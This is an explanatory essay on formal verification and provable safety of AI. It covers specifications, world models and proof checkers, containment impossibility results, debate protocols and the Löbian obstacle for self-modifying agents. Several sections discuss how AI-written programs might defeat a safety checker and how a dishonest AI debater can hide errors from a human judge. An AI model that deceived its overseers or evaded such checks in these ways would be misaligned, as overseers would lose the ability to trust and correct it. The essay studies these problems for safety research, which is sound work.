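# Provable safety and formal verification of AI: what has been proved, and where the axioms and definitions fail

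## What a safety proof says and where it can fail

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose effects are good for people by their own judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularised the term. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features he thought would produce a benevolent AI. Most researchers now call the same aim aligned AI.

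Researchers in part of this field try to use mathematics to settle whether advanced AI systems will be friendly or dangerous. Some prove theorems about idealised agents. Others use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property in every case the model allows. Testing, by contrast, covers only the scenarios somebody thought to run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI systems, partly because AI coding agents may make this very laborious technique practical for wide use. It also acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk.

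### A cart and its proof

A toy example has all the parts of such a proof. A cart starts at cell 0 of a track with cells numbered 0 to 10, and cell 10 holds a hazard. At every clock tick, a controller reads the cart's position, *p*, and moves the cart forward one cell if *p* is 7 or less. Otherwise the cart stays where it is.

The specification is the formal statement of the property that the proof must establish, which here is "the cart never enters cell 10". The axioms are the statements that the proof assumes: the cart starts at 0, a command to step raises *p* by exactly one, a command to stay leaves *p* unchanged, and nothing else moves the cart. Together they make up the world model, the proof's mathematical description of the environment. A definition fixes what a term refers to. For example, "position" means the number of the cell the cart occupies. A theorem is a statement that follows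 from the axioms and definitions by logic alone. The theorem for the cart is that *p* never exceeds 8.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds at the start, and that whenever the claim holds at one tick, it also holds at the next.

- At the start *p* is 0, which is no more than 8.
- Suppose *p* is at most 8 at some tick. If *p* is 7 or less, the cart steps forward and its new position is at most 8. If *p* is 8, the cart stays at 8.

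So the cart never gets past cell 8 and cannot reach cell 10. Even the axiom about the starting cell matters, because a cart placed at cell 9 breaks the bound before it moves.

Researchers have proved similar theorems about more realistic machines. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) models a robot's control decisions together with its continuous physical motion, and proves that the robot avoids collisions. Safety alone is not enough, because a cart that never moves satisfies "never enter cell 10" but is useless. The paper therefore also proves liveness properties, which state that the robot can reach waypoints and pass through intersections.

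Anyone can check the cart's proof by eye. Proofs about real software can be far too long for that, so verifiers use a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof. *A “Self-Verifying” Theorem Prover* (Davis and Moore, 2009) describes a checker that takes a formula and a purported proof and answers yes or no. Its rules of inference are very simple; one allows the step from "A or A" to "A". A proof may be very hard to find, but whatever finds it need not be trustworthy if the checker is. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes a division of labour on this basis: a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023), an early statement of the approach now called guaranteed safe AI, that checking takes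 little computation and needs only inexpensive, very reliable hardware.

The checker belongs to the trusted base: everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it claims, and that the proof does not itself establish. *Containment Verification* (2026) has an unusually explicit inventory. The work concerns software that stands between an AI agent and the outside world and restricts what the agent can do. Its proof includes the same two parts as the cart's, one for the initial state and one for the inductive step, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks them. Several things remain to trust afterwards:

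- the policy that says which actions may pass;
- the relations that link the abstract model to the running program;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code;
- the assumption that every real effect of the agent passes through the events in the model.

The list includes neither the AI nor its training. This makes the method attractive, because nobody has to understand the AI to complete the proof. But the last item is an assumption about the deployed system, and a proof about the model cannot establish it.

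### Five ways to break the guarantee

If a person is standing in cell 5, the cart still drives through that cell on its way to cell 8, and the theorem remains true because the specification forbids only cell 10. An engineer could add the rule "never enter an occupied cell", but the model contains no people, so the engineer would first have to add them, along with some assumption about how they move. This is a nuisance for a cart, but for an AI system that acts across a whole economy, it is hard to see where the list of forbidden outcomes would end.

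The world model can also be wrong. Suppose the controller orders one step from cell 7, but a wheel slips and the cart travels three cells, to cell 10. The axiom that a step moves the cart one cell is then false, so the theorem does not apply to the cart on the track. The natural repair is to weaken the axiom so that a step may move the cart one, two or three cells. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), describes the standard way to derive a safe controller from such a model. The method treats the environment as an adversary, finds all the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, and permits only actions that are certain to end in one of those states. For the slipping cart, these states are cells 0 to 9, since the cart can always stay put, and the controller may step only from cell 6 or below. The new theorem is that *p* never exceeds 9. But the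 guarantees are, as Cano Córdoba puts it, "only as good as the model", and a slip of four cells from cell 6 would still take the cart to cell 10. Mitsch and colleagues made the same kind of repair when they extended their proofs to uncertain sensors and disturbed actuators. Such repairs can make the assumptions much more plausible, but they cannot remove the need for them.

Suppose that "position" in the theorem means the sensor reading, and that the sensor reads two cells low. The cart starts at cell 2 with a reading of 0. Each step raises the reading by one, as the axioms require, and the cart stops when the reading is 8. The theorem and all its axioms are true, but the cart is in cell 10. The fault is in the definition, which doesn't match the intended concept, the real-world notion that a formal term is supposed to capture. This kind of mismatch is easy to spot with "position" but much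 harder to spot with "harm", "power" or "what people want".

An error in the proof itself is different, because the theorem may then be false. For example, a proof checker might have a bug that lets it accept the step from "*p* is at most 8" to "*p* + 1 is at most 8". Anyone could then "prove" the bound for a controller that always moves the cart forward, even though that cart reaches the hazard after ten moves. Logicians call a checker sound if it accepts no false statement. This one is unsound, so its approval doesn't show that a theorem is true, even when the theorem happens to be true.

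The last place the proof can fail is the implementation, because the hardware can miscompute even if the controller's program is correct. Suppose the processor stores the position in four binary digits, and the leftmost digit is stuck at 0. Cell 8, which is 1000 in binary, is then stored as 0000, so the controller acts as if the cart were at the start of the track and moves it to cell 9. That position, 1001, is stored as 0001, so the controller moves the cart forward again.

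The boundaries between the five depend partly on how the engineer defines terms and states axioms. If the engineer had kept "position" for the true cell and added the axiom "the reading equals the position", the bad sensor would have counted as a failure of the world model. More importantly, a reader who checks the proof line by line can catch only the bad inference, because the other four faults leave every line valid. Later sections examine these five points of failure (specification, world model, definition, proof and implementation) in real theorems and systems.

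### Markov decision processes

Many theorems about AI agents use a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state from the current one under each action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

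The cart's controller is a policy. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a three-cell slip, the original policy is no longer certain to avoid the hazard in cell 10, and the best available theorem is that the cart ends there with probability just under 1 percent. The figure is below 1 percent because only a slip from cell 7 puts the cart in cell 10, and an earlier slip occasionally carries it past cell 7. A reward can also misspecify the goal. If the cart earns one point for each cell it advances and loses nothing at the hazard, the best policy is to drive into cell 10, because that earns ten points and stopping at cell 8 earns eight.

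### What "provably secure" meant in cryptography

Cryptographers had found decades earlier that a system can be unsafe despite a theorem about its security. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, proposed a function for signing electronic messages. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, *n*. The function takes a number *x* to *x*(*x* + *b*) modulo *n*, the remainder when *x*(*x* + *b*) is divided by *n*, where *b* is also public. To sign a message, the owner computes a number from it and finds an *x* that the function takes to that number. Anyone can check the signature. Producing one amounts to extracting a square root modulo *n*, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes.

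Rabin proved that forging signatures is as hard as factoring *n*. The proof is a reduction, which turns any method for solving one problem into a method for solving another. A forger who has an algorithm for square roots modulo *n* can use it to factor *n*. The forger picks a random number *k*, squares it modulo *n*, and runs the algorithm on the result. Apart from negligible cases, the square has four roots and does not reveal which one was *k*. So with probability one half the algorithm returns a root *k*′ that is neither *k* nor −*k*, and then the greatest common divisor of *k* − *k*′ and *n* is one of the secret primes.

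For example, let *n* be 77 and *k* be 10. The square of *k* is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the algorithm returns 32, its difference from *k* is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7. The other two roots don't give a factor, so one tries again with a new *k*.

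If the root-finding algorithm takes *F*(*n*) steps, factoring takes about 2*F*(*n*) + 2 log₂ *n* steps on average. A second theorem covers algorithms that succeed only some of the time. A method that forges one signature in a thousand would still factor *n* in about 2,000 *F*(*n*) + 2 log₂ *n* steps. This was an advance on the earlier RSA scheme, because breaking RSA is at most as hard as factoring and might be easier.

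The result is still conditional, because Rabin assumed without proof that factoring large numbers is practically impossible. The theorem also covers only an attacker who works alone from the public key. An attacker who can persuade the owner to extract square roots on request can follow the reduction in the security proof, using the owner's answers in place of the algorithm's, and find the primes after a few tries. Rabin had considered a version of this threat to signatures. He thought it was not serious, because the owner scrambles each message before signing it, but he also had the owner add a random suffix to each message so that an attacker could not control the number whose root the owner extracts.

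### What "provably friendly" could mean

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, used this history to correct a common impression of the institute in the MIRI essay *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The essay gives three reasons why the term "provable security" misleads. Security proofs rest on unproved assumptions about how hard certain problems are to solve. The formal requirements may leave out things an attacker can do, such as learning from a system's error messages or power consumption. And published proofs are sometimes wrong, as was the proof for one "provably secure" signature scheme.

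Muehlhauser then applied the argument to AI. Nobody can be completely certain that a formal specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning from it contains no error. He expected the specification to be much harder to get right than in computer security, because it involves a good deal of philosophy, and humans have a poor record in philosophy. Proofs complement testing and offer more confidence, all else equal, than one could otherwise have, and more precision than any other method.

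This seems right, but the essay's slogan also makes a stronger claim, that a system might work if its builders prove it correct and definitely will not work if they don't. The cryptographic examples show how proofs fall short, which is no evidence that unproved systems must fail. The essay does not call for a proof of an entire AI. A footnote suggests that perhaps only the top control layer of an early system would need to be simple enough to prove correct.

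Yudkowsky made the case that proof is necessary for AI systems that rewrite themselves. Critics often took him to be promising a mathematical guarantee of good outcomes. Muehlhauser could not find him using the phrase "provably Friendly", but a later addition to Muehlhauser's essay lists similar phrases, including "provably correct Friendly AI" from October 2008. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, is clearer about the intended scope. The guarantee is supposed to cover the criterion by which the AI searches for actions, but not the external consequences of those actions, and to survive a billion successive self-modifications.

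The argument for proof is that small risks add up over many self-modifications. If each modification carries an independent chance *ε* of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive *N* modifications is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. Even if *ε* is one in a billion, far lower than any test could establish, the goals have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a billion modifications. Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) concludes that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic. With proofs, if the axioms are true, each correctly proved modification is safe, and the risk does not grow with the number of modifications. In a 2005 mailing-list comment quoted in MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky said he was not claiming certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, he argued, a proof of ten thousand steps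 is as reliable as a proof of ten: "There are no independent sources of failure."

Provable safety in this sense replaces a billion small risks with one large risk, that the axioms are false. If they are false, or if the goals were wrong from the beginning, the proofs offer no protection, and an AI could keep a mistaken goal through every rewrite. The argument also assumes that the machine checks each proof and installs each change without error. Yudkowsky pointed to the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip, which makes the assumption reasonable for early self-modifications. But over a billion rewrites, even a very small rate of undetected hardware faults would bring back the independent chances of failure that the proofs were supposed to remove.

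## What no general checker can decide, and what a weak checker can verify

The cart's proof covers one controller on one track. Nobody can build the far more useful tool that would take the code of any AI system and always report correctly whether the system is safe. The reason lies in the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program eventually halts or runs forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and every input.

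Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program halts on any input. A programmer could then write a program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses the algorithm to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore loops if the algorithm's answer is that it halts, and halts if the answer is that it loops. The algorithm is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

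A question is undecidable if no algorithm always finishes with the right answer. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result by proving that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how the code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem therefore applies to "never outputs a forbidden command" but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which is easy to check because it concerns only the text.

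### From halting to harm

For any program P, one can write an agent that first simulates P in isolation and then, if the simulation ends, does something harmful. This agent is harmful if and only if P halts, so an algorithm that correctly classified every such agent as safe or harmful would solve the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that uses only ordinary code. A program checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if the number is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, holds that no such number exists. The program is safe, meaning that it never opens the safe, exactly if the conjecture is true. It will pass any test of reasonable length, since nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody can currently certify it.

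If a program opens the safe, an observer can confirm this by running it long enough, and anyone can check the result by running it for the same number of steps. But no amount of watching proves that a program will never open the safe. Pérez-Acle shows that for some other rules, neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. It publishes "0" immediately for one secret, but for the other only after a simulation of P ends. An observer waiting for the second report cannot know whether it is late or will never come, so even a leak may be impossible to confirm.

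A checker that accepts only safe programs must therefore miss some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle constructs an example. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker accepted such a certificate, it would have approved an unsafe program. A sound checker therefore never accepts one, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker's code. Anyone who trusts the checker can see that the program is safe, but the checker cannot use that reasoning without proving its own soundness. Löb's theorem poses the same obstacle for agents that reason about their own proofs.

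### "Superintelligence cannot be contained"

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting argument to AI systems far more intelligent than people. They split containment into the harming problem, which is to decide whether a program R with input D will harm humans, and the control problem, which is to run R on D if and only if it will not harm them. Their program HaltHarm takes a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) and an input for it, runs the machine, and executes a harmful routine if the machine halts. A solution to the harming problem would therefore settle whether any machine halts, so the harming problem is undecidable and the control problem has no general solution.

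Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that its input may include anything such a machine could receive, and that its language has at least one operation that harms humans. The Max Planck Society presented the conclusion to a general audience in a press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

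The theorem is correct, but the paper's title overstates it. The paper defines containment as stopping every harmful run and allowing all others. A checker that stops every harmful run and a few harmless ones does not meet this definition, though it would satisfy most people. The paper correctly concludes that the best available outcome is a small but positive error rate, but the errors can all be harmless runs that the checker stops. A checker that approves a program only when it has a proof of safety will never approve a harmful one, as long as its axioms are true.

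The assumption about simulation also supports less than it seems to, because a program can simulate any Turing machine without letting the result decide whether it does harm. Web browsers run arbitrary code from websites, and their designers restrict what that code can do to the user's files without predicting whether it halts. The containment software in the previous section works the same way. A sensible inspector would reject HaltHarm itself, because the harmful routine is visible in its code and some inputs obviously trigger it, even though the exact set of those inputs is undecidable.

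The best-known reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. It points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Omohundro defends provably safe systems in the same way, arguing that nobody needs to verify general software if engineers design their own software for verification.

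Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as its input. The choice of language does not help their argument, since the cart's controller is just as easy to verify when written in Python. Their point about the world is stronger, but it concerns how hard it is to write a world model and a specification of harm, and the halting problem adds nothing to it. In their proof, harm is a single labelled operation, which is the easiest possible case.

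CSER also argues that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The Goldbach example suggests otherwise, since a mathematician might write that search in the course of ordinary work. Still, such programs seem to be uncommon. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat a checker, and found that the obstruction arises in the adversarial programs rather than in typical ones. This is only partly reassuring if an AI wrote the program and may try to defeat the checker.

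The gatekeeper can put the burden on the program's author instead of classifying every program itself. According to Pérez-Acle, it needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. If the gatekeeper's only obligation is to admit programs whose code contains no command to open the safe, a simple scan of the text is enough. How much useful work the listed programs can do is an open question. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that nobody designed for verification, and checking even simple properties of such networks can take a great deal of computation.

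The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. He introduced the term "unverifiability" in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes Yampolskiy's notion as broad and informal, covering the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. Nobody can verify everything at once, because every proof has a trusted base, but this does not prevent anyone from verifying a stated property under stated assumptions.

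### Do complex cases escape every verifier?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) bases its argument on information instead of halting. It represents a single interaction with an AI system as an instance *x*, a binary string that encodes an input *z*, the system's output *y*, and a policy Π, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car. The instance complies, written P(*x*), if the output satisfies the policy on that input.

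The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Hasan assumes that a sizeable share of all strings comply with the policy, at infinitely many lengths. Some compliant strings must then be highly complex, because there are too few short programs to print them all.

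The main theorem concerns a fixed formal system whose theorems are all true and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For every sufficiently large number *n*, the system cannot prove any statement of the form "*x* complies, and K(*x*) is greater than *n*". The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's work from 1974:

- Suppose the system proves such statements for arbitrarily large *n*.
- Write a program that lists the system's proofs until it finds one for the chosen *n*, and then prints the string *x* that the statement is about.
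- This program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* digits to write down.
- So a program much shorter than *n* prints *x*, although the system proved that no program of length *n* or less can do so.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proofs of a combined statement, and the obstacle is the part "K(*x*) is greater than *n*", which a verifier does not need to prove. Suppose a car must brake whenever the first digit of its sensor reading is 1, and the reading is a million random digits long. At least half of all possible outcomes comply, and nearly all of them are extremely complex, but a checker needs to read only two digits, one in the input and one in the output. In general, if an algorithm can decide whether an output satisfies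 the policy, a system that can describe the algorithm's steps can prove every true case, however complex.

Every verifier misses some compliant instances if the policy concerns what a program will do over unlimited time. This is because of the halting problem and has little to do with complexity. The paper's practical advice, to attach a proof to each output, is sensible and doesn't depend on the corollary. The advice conflicts with the corollary, because if a compliant instance had no proof in the verifier's system, there would be no proof to attach.

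Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any finite set of guardrails on an AI system leaves some input that gets around it. Gödel's 1931 theorem shows that a consistent formal system leaves some true statement unproved if it can express basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. A prompt filter is not obviously such a system, and a filter that refuses every request is finite but has no prompt that gets around it.

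Even where the comparison with incompleteness fits, it implies only that a filter would refuse some harmless requests. An incomplete system fails to prove some truths, but it does not have to prove any falsehoods. The conclusion that the filter must admit a harmful request also requires assuming that it accepts every harmless one, or at least so many that it cannot be cautious. That may well be true of commercial chatbots, which are supposed to answer almost anything. If so, the argument depends largely on the demand for usefulness, and Gödel's theorem alone does not show that a narrower system has the same weakness.

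### Finite machines

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. On a finite machine, safety is decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, someone can run it in isolation for an hour. Safety can be decided even without a time limit, because a deterministic program with *m* bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^*m* states. After 2^*m* steps it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so if it has done nothing forbidden by then, it never will.

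The check can take an impractical amount of computation, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A cleverer checker cannot always avoid this work. Pérez-Acle describes a version of Contrary that runs the checker on the program's own code, with a limit of T steps, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. Any verdict that comes well before the limit is therefore wrong. A checker that is right about every program must sometimes spend roughly the whole T steps, and it might as well run the program in a sandbox and block the forbidden operation if it comes up. Blocking works only for harms that the sandbox can recognise and stop in time.

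These limits describe worst cases. The proof by induction for the cart stays the same even on a track with 2³⁰⁰ cells, because it relies on the structure of the controller and doesn't require listing the states. Verifying real programs depends on finding such structure, and designing for verification means writing programs that have it.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building only AI systems that provably halt. It assumes a "judge function", a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. Standard neural networks perform a fixed number of operations for each input, so they always halt. If inputs are L bits long, one can in principle try all 2^L of them and apply the judge to each result. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as the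 system produces it, and substitute a harmless default whenever the judge returns false.

Safety is decidable under the proposal because programs must halt and inputs have a fixed maximum length. Halting alone is not enough, though the paper sometimes suggests that it is. For example, a program could take a number *n*, simulate another program P for *n* steps, and give a bad answer if P has halted by then and a safe one otherwise. This program always halts, but it is safe for every *n* exactly if P never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every P.

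An agent may run forever even if its language model halts after each reply, because a loop can keep calling the model. A judge that sees one reply at a time also cannot verify that a long sequence of actions is safe. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They want that limit to be nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2^1,000,000, with perhaps 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine. A computer that checked a billion billion cases per second would take about two weeks to check 2⁸⁰ cases.

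The paper also suggests a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. This is a much weaker safeguard than the counter, which stops the system whatever it is trying to do. The penalty works only if the system really maximises that utility function, which is the kind of thing a verifier was supposed to establish. The paper says that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned, and that the judge function is the main practical difficulty.

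Gumbau Mezquita objects that the restriction to finite machines does not help with systems that modify themselves. The objection uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any Turing machine, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt, and some finite structure satisfies that sentence if and only if the machine halts. So no algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, even though an algorithm can check a sentence against any one finite structure. A certificate for an AI's current configuration therefore does not automatically extend to the next one it adopts.

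The warning about certificates that expire is fair, but Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting certification. The underlying theorem again covers arbitrary systems. If a fixed filter blocks a forbidden command and the program inside cannot alter the filter, the command stays blocked however often the program rewrites itself. Yudkowsky's proposal, in which an AI makes only changes it has proved safe, also restricts which configurations can come next.

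### How a weak judge can check a strong machine

A checker can do much more with help from a powerful machine than it can alone, even if the machine is untrusted. The simplest kind of help is a certificate, which is evidence that an answer is correct. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check, meaning that the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the question.

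A checker can verify more if it can ask questions. For example, a colour-blind person holds a red and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they differ. She hides the balls behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So 20 correct answers convince her that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Around 1990 they proved that a quick checker that asks random questions can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the time needed is exponential.

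*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method for supervising AI systems, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides who wins. The paper proves that, in an idealised version with optimal play by both debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who inspects only a single argument is limited to NP.

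A simple game shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute about a long computation. Debater A claims that a program, started in a known state, will be in state *s* after N steps and will have done nothing forbidden on the way. Debater B disagrees. A must name the program's state at the halfway point, and B chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains, and the judge checks that step.

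- If A's claim is true, A can always name the true midpoint. Both halves are then true, and A wins whichever one B disputes.
- If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint A names. B disputes that half each time, and the last step is wrong.

Each round halves the number of steps, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. Exhaustively checking a program with 300 bits of memory may take 2³⁰⁰ steps, but the debate about it takes 300 rounds. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because the number of steps, N, must be finite. The judge must also be able to recognise a forbidden step.

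The debaters must do the computation that the judge avoids, which is easy to miss because the theorem assumes they play optimally. To name the true midpoint of a run of 2³⁰⁰ steps, A would generally have to simulate an impossible number of steps, and B would need similar knowledge to pick the false half. If either makes a mistake, the judge may reach the wrong verdict without noticing. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce debaters who play optimally.

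In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras presented debate protocols in which the honest debater wins with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. The halving game works this way when N is a million, because an honest debater can run the program, and extra computation can't make its opponent's false step true. Their results also cover computations that involve chance and consult human judgement. However, the protocols apply to a narrower range of questions, since the honest debater must be able to carry out the computation at issue.

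Many real disputes do not come with such a computation. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the resulting difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater offers a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. Suppose *n* is the product of two large secret primes, and the dishonest debater claims that *n* is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *n* into a hundred blocks and asserts of each block that no number in it divides *n*. Exactly one of these assertions is false. A quick test tells the honest debater that *n* is not prime, but to find the false assertion it would have to factor *n*. If it challenges a block at random, it will probably pick a true assertion and lose. In this example the honest debater could teach the judge the quick test, but other obfuscated arguments may not have such a simple answer.

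The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every argument whose opponent says it contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a correct argument too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the debaters' roles. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each of them a probability. The prover then picks a smaller claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator no longer has to locate the error. In the example, it can give every block a 99 percent chance of containing no divisor, and a prover that doesn't know the factors will struggle to show that any of these estimates is wrong.

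The guarantee is that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It depends on a stability assumption, which is roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the verdict on the main claim. The argument by blocks violates this assumption, because whether the number is prime or composite depends on the difference between 99 and 100 percent on each block. An honest prover with a true claim therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences. It is unknown how often such an argument exists for the questions people would want to ask an advanced AI.

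## Agents that reason about their own proofs

Yudkowsky proposed that a self-modifying AI should make only the changes it has proved safe. The most important changes would replace the part of the AI that makes decisions, so the AI would be building a successor and handing control to it. If the successor also acts only on proofs, it will do only what it can prove safe. To conclude from this that the successor is safe, the AI must also prove that whatever the successor can prove safe is safe. A consistent AI cannot prove this about a successor with the same axioms and rules of proof.

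### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a formal system that can prove the basic facts of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the sentence φ. Kurt Gödel found a way to write statements about T's proofs as statements about numbers, so T can express "T proves φ", written □φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means that T is consistent.

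Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

An inconsistent system can prove it, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. Such a proof would therefore be no reassurance anyway.

Martin Löb published a more general theorem in 1955:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove the sentence □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") only when T also proves φ, even though anyone who trusts T will accept the sentence for every φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent.

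*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) sets out the proof line by line. It uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". More exactly, T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Assume that T also proves □φ → φ. T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ.
2. T can verify any proof it has, so T also proves □ψ.
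3. From these two results T proves φ. So □ψ → □φ.
4. By the assumption, □φ → φ. So □ψ → φ.
5. This is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ, and can therefore prove □ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give φ.

The same argument is a problem for some standard logics of knowledge. In these logics, □φ means "the agent knows φ", and □φ → φ is an axiom because nobody can know something false. If the agent knows this axiom and can express sentences like ψ, it ends up "knowing" everything. *Löb-Safe Logics* argues that logicians have to build systems that avoid this, since people can reason about self-referential sentences and any advanced AI will be able to as well.

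### Why the parent cannot approve a copy

Suppose the cart from the first section has a controller that acts only on proofs in a system T, which includes the cart's axioms. It steps forward from cell *c* only if it has found a proof of Safe(*c*), the sentence "a step forward from cell *c* does not enter the hazard". This controller, the parent, considers handing the cart to a faster successor that follows the same rule.

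- Before handing over, the parent must prove that every step the successor takes will be safe.
- All it knows about a step from cell *c* is that the successor will have found a proof of Safe(*c*) in T.
- So for every *c*, it needs to prove □Safe(*c*) → Safe(*c*).
- By Löb's theorem, T then proves Safe(*c*) for every *c*, including cell 9, where the next cell is the hazard.

The parent could therefore approve its successor only if T proved every step safe. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem reveals the same obstacle. T already proves that a step from cell 9 is unsafe, so the successor could find a proof that the step is safe only if T were inconsistent. To rule that out, the parent would have to prove in T that T is consistent, which the theorem shows is impossible if T is consistent.

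This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, is more serious than the familiar complaint that some safe changes have no proof, because the parent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. The parent could check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, but then the parent would still be making every decision.

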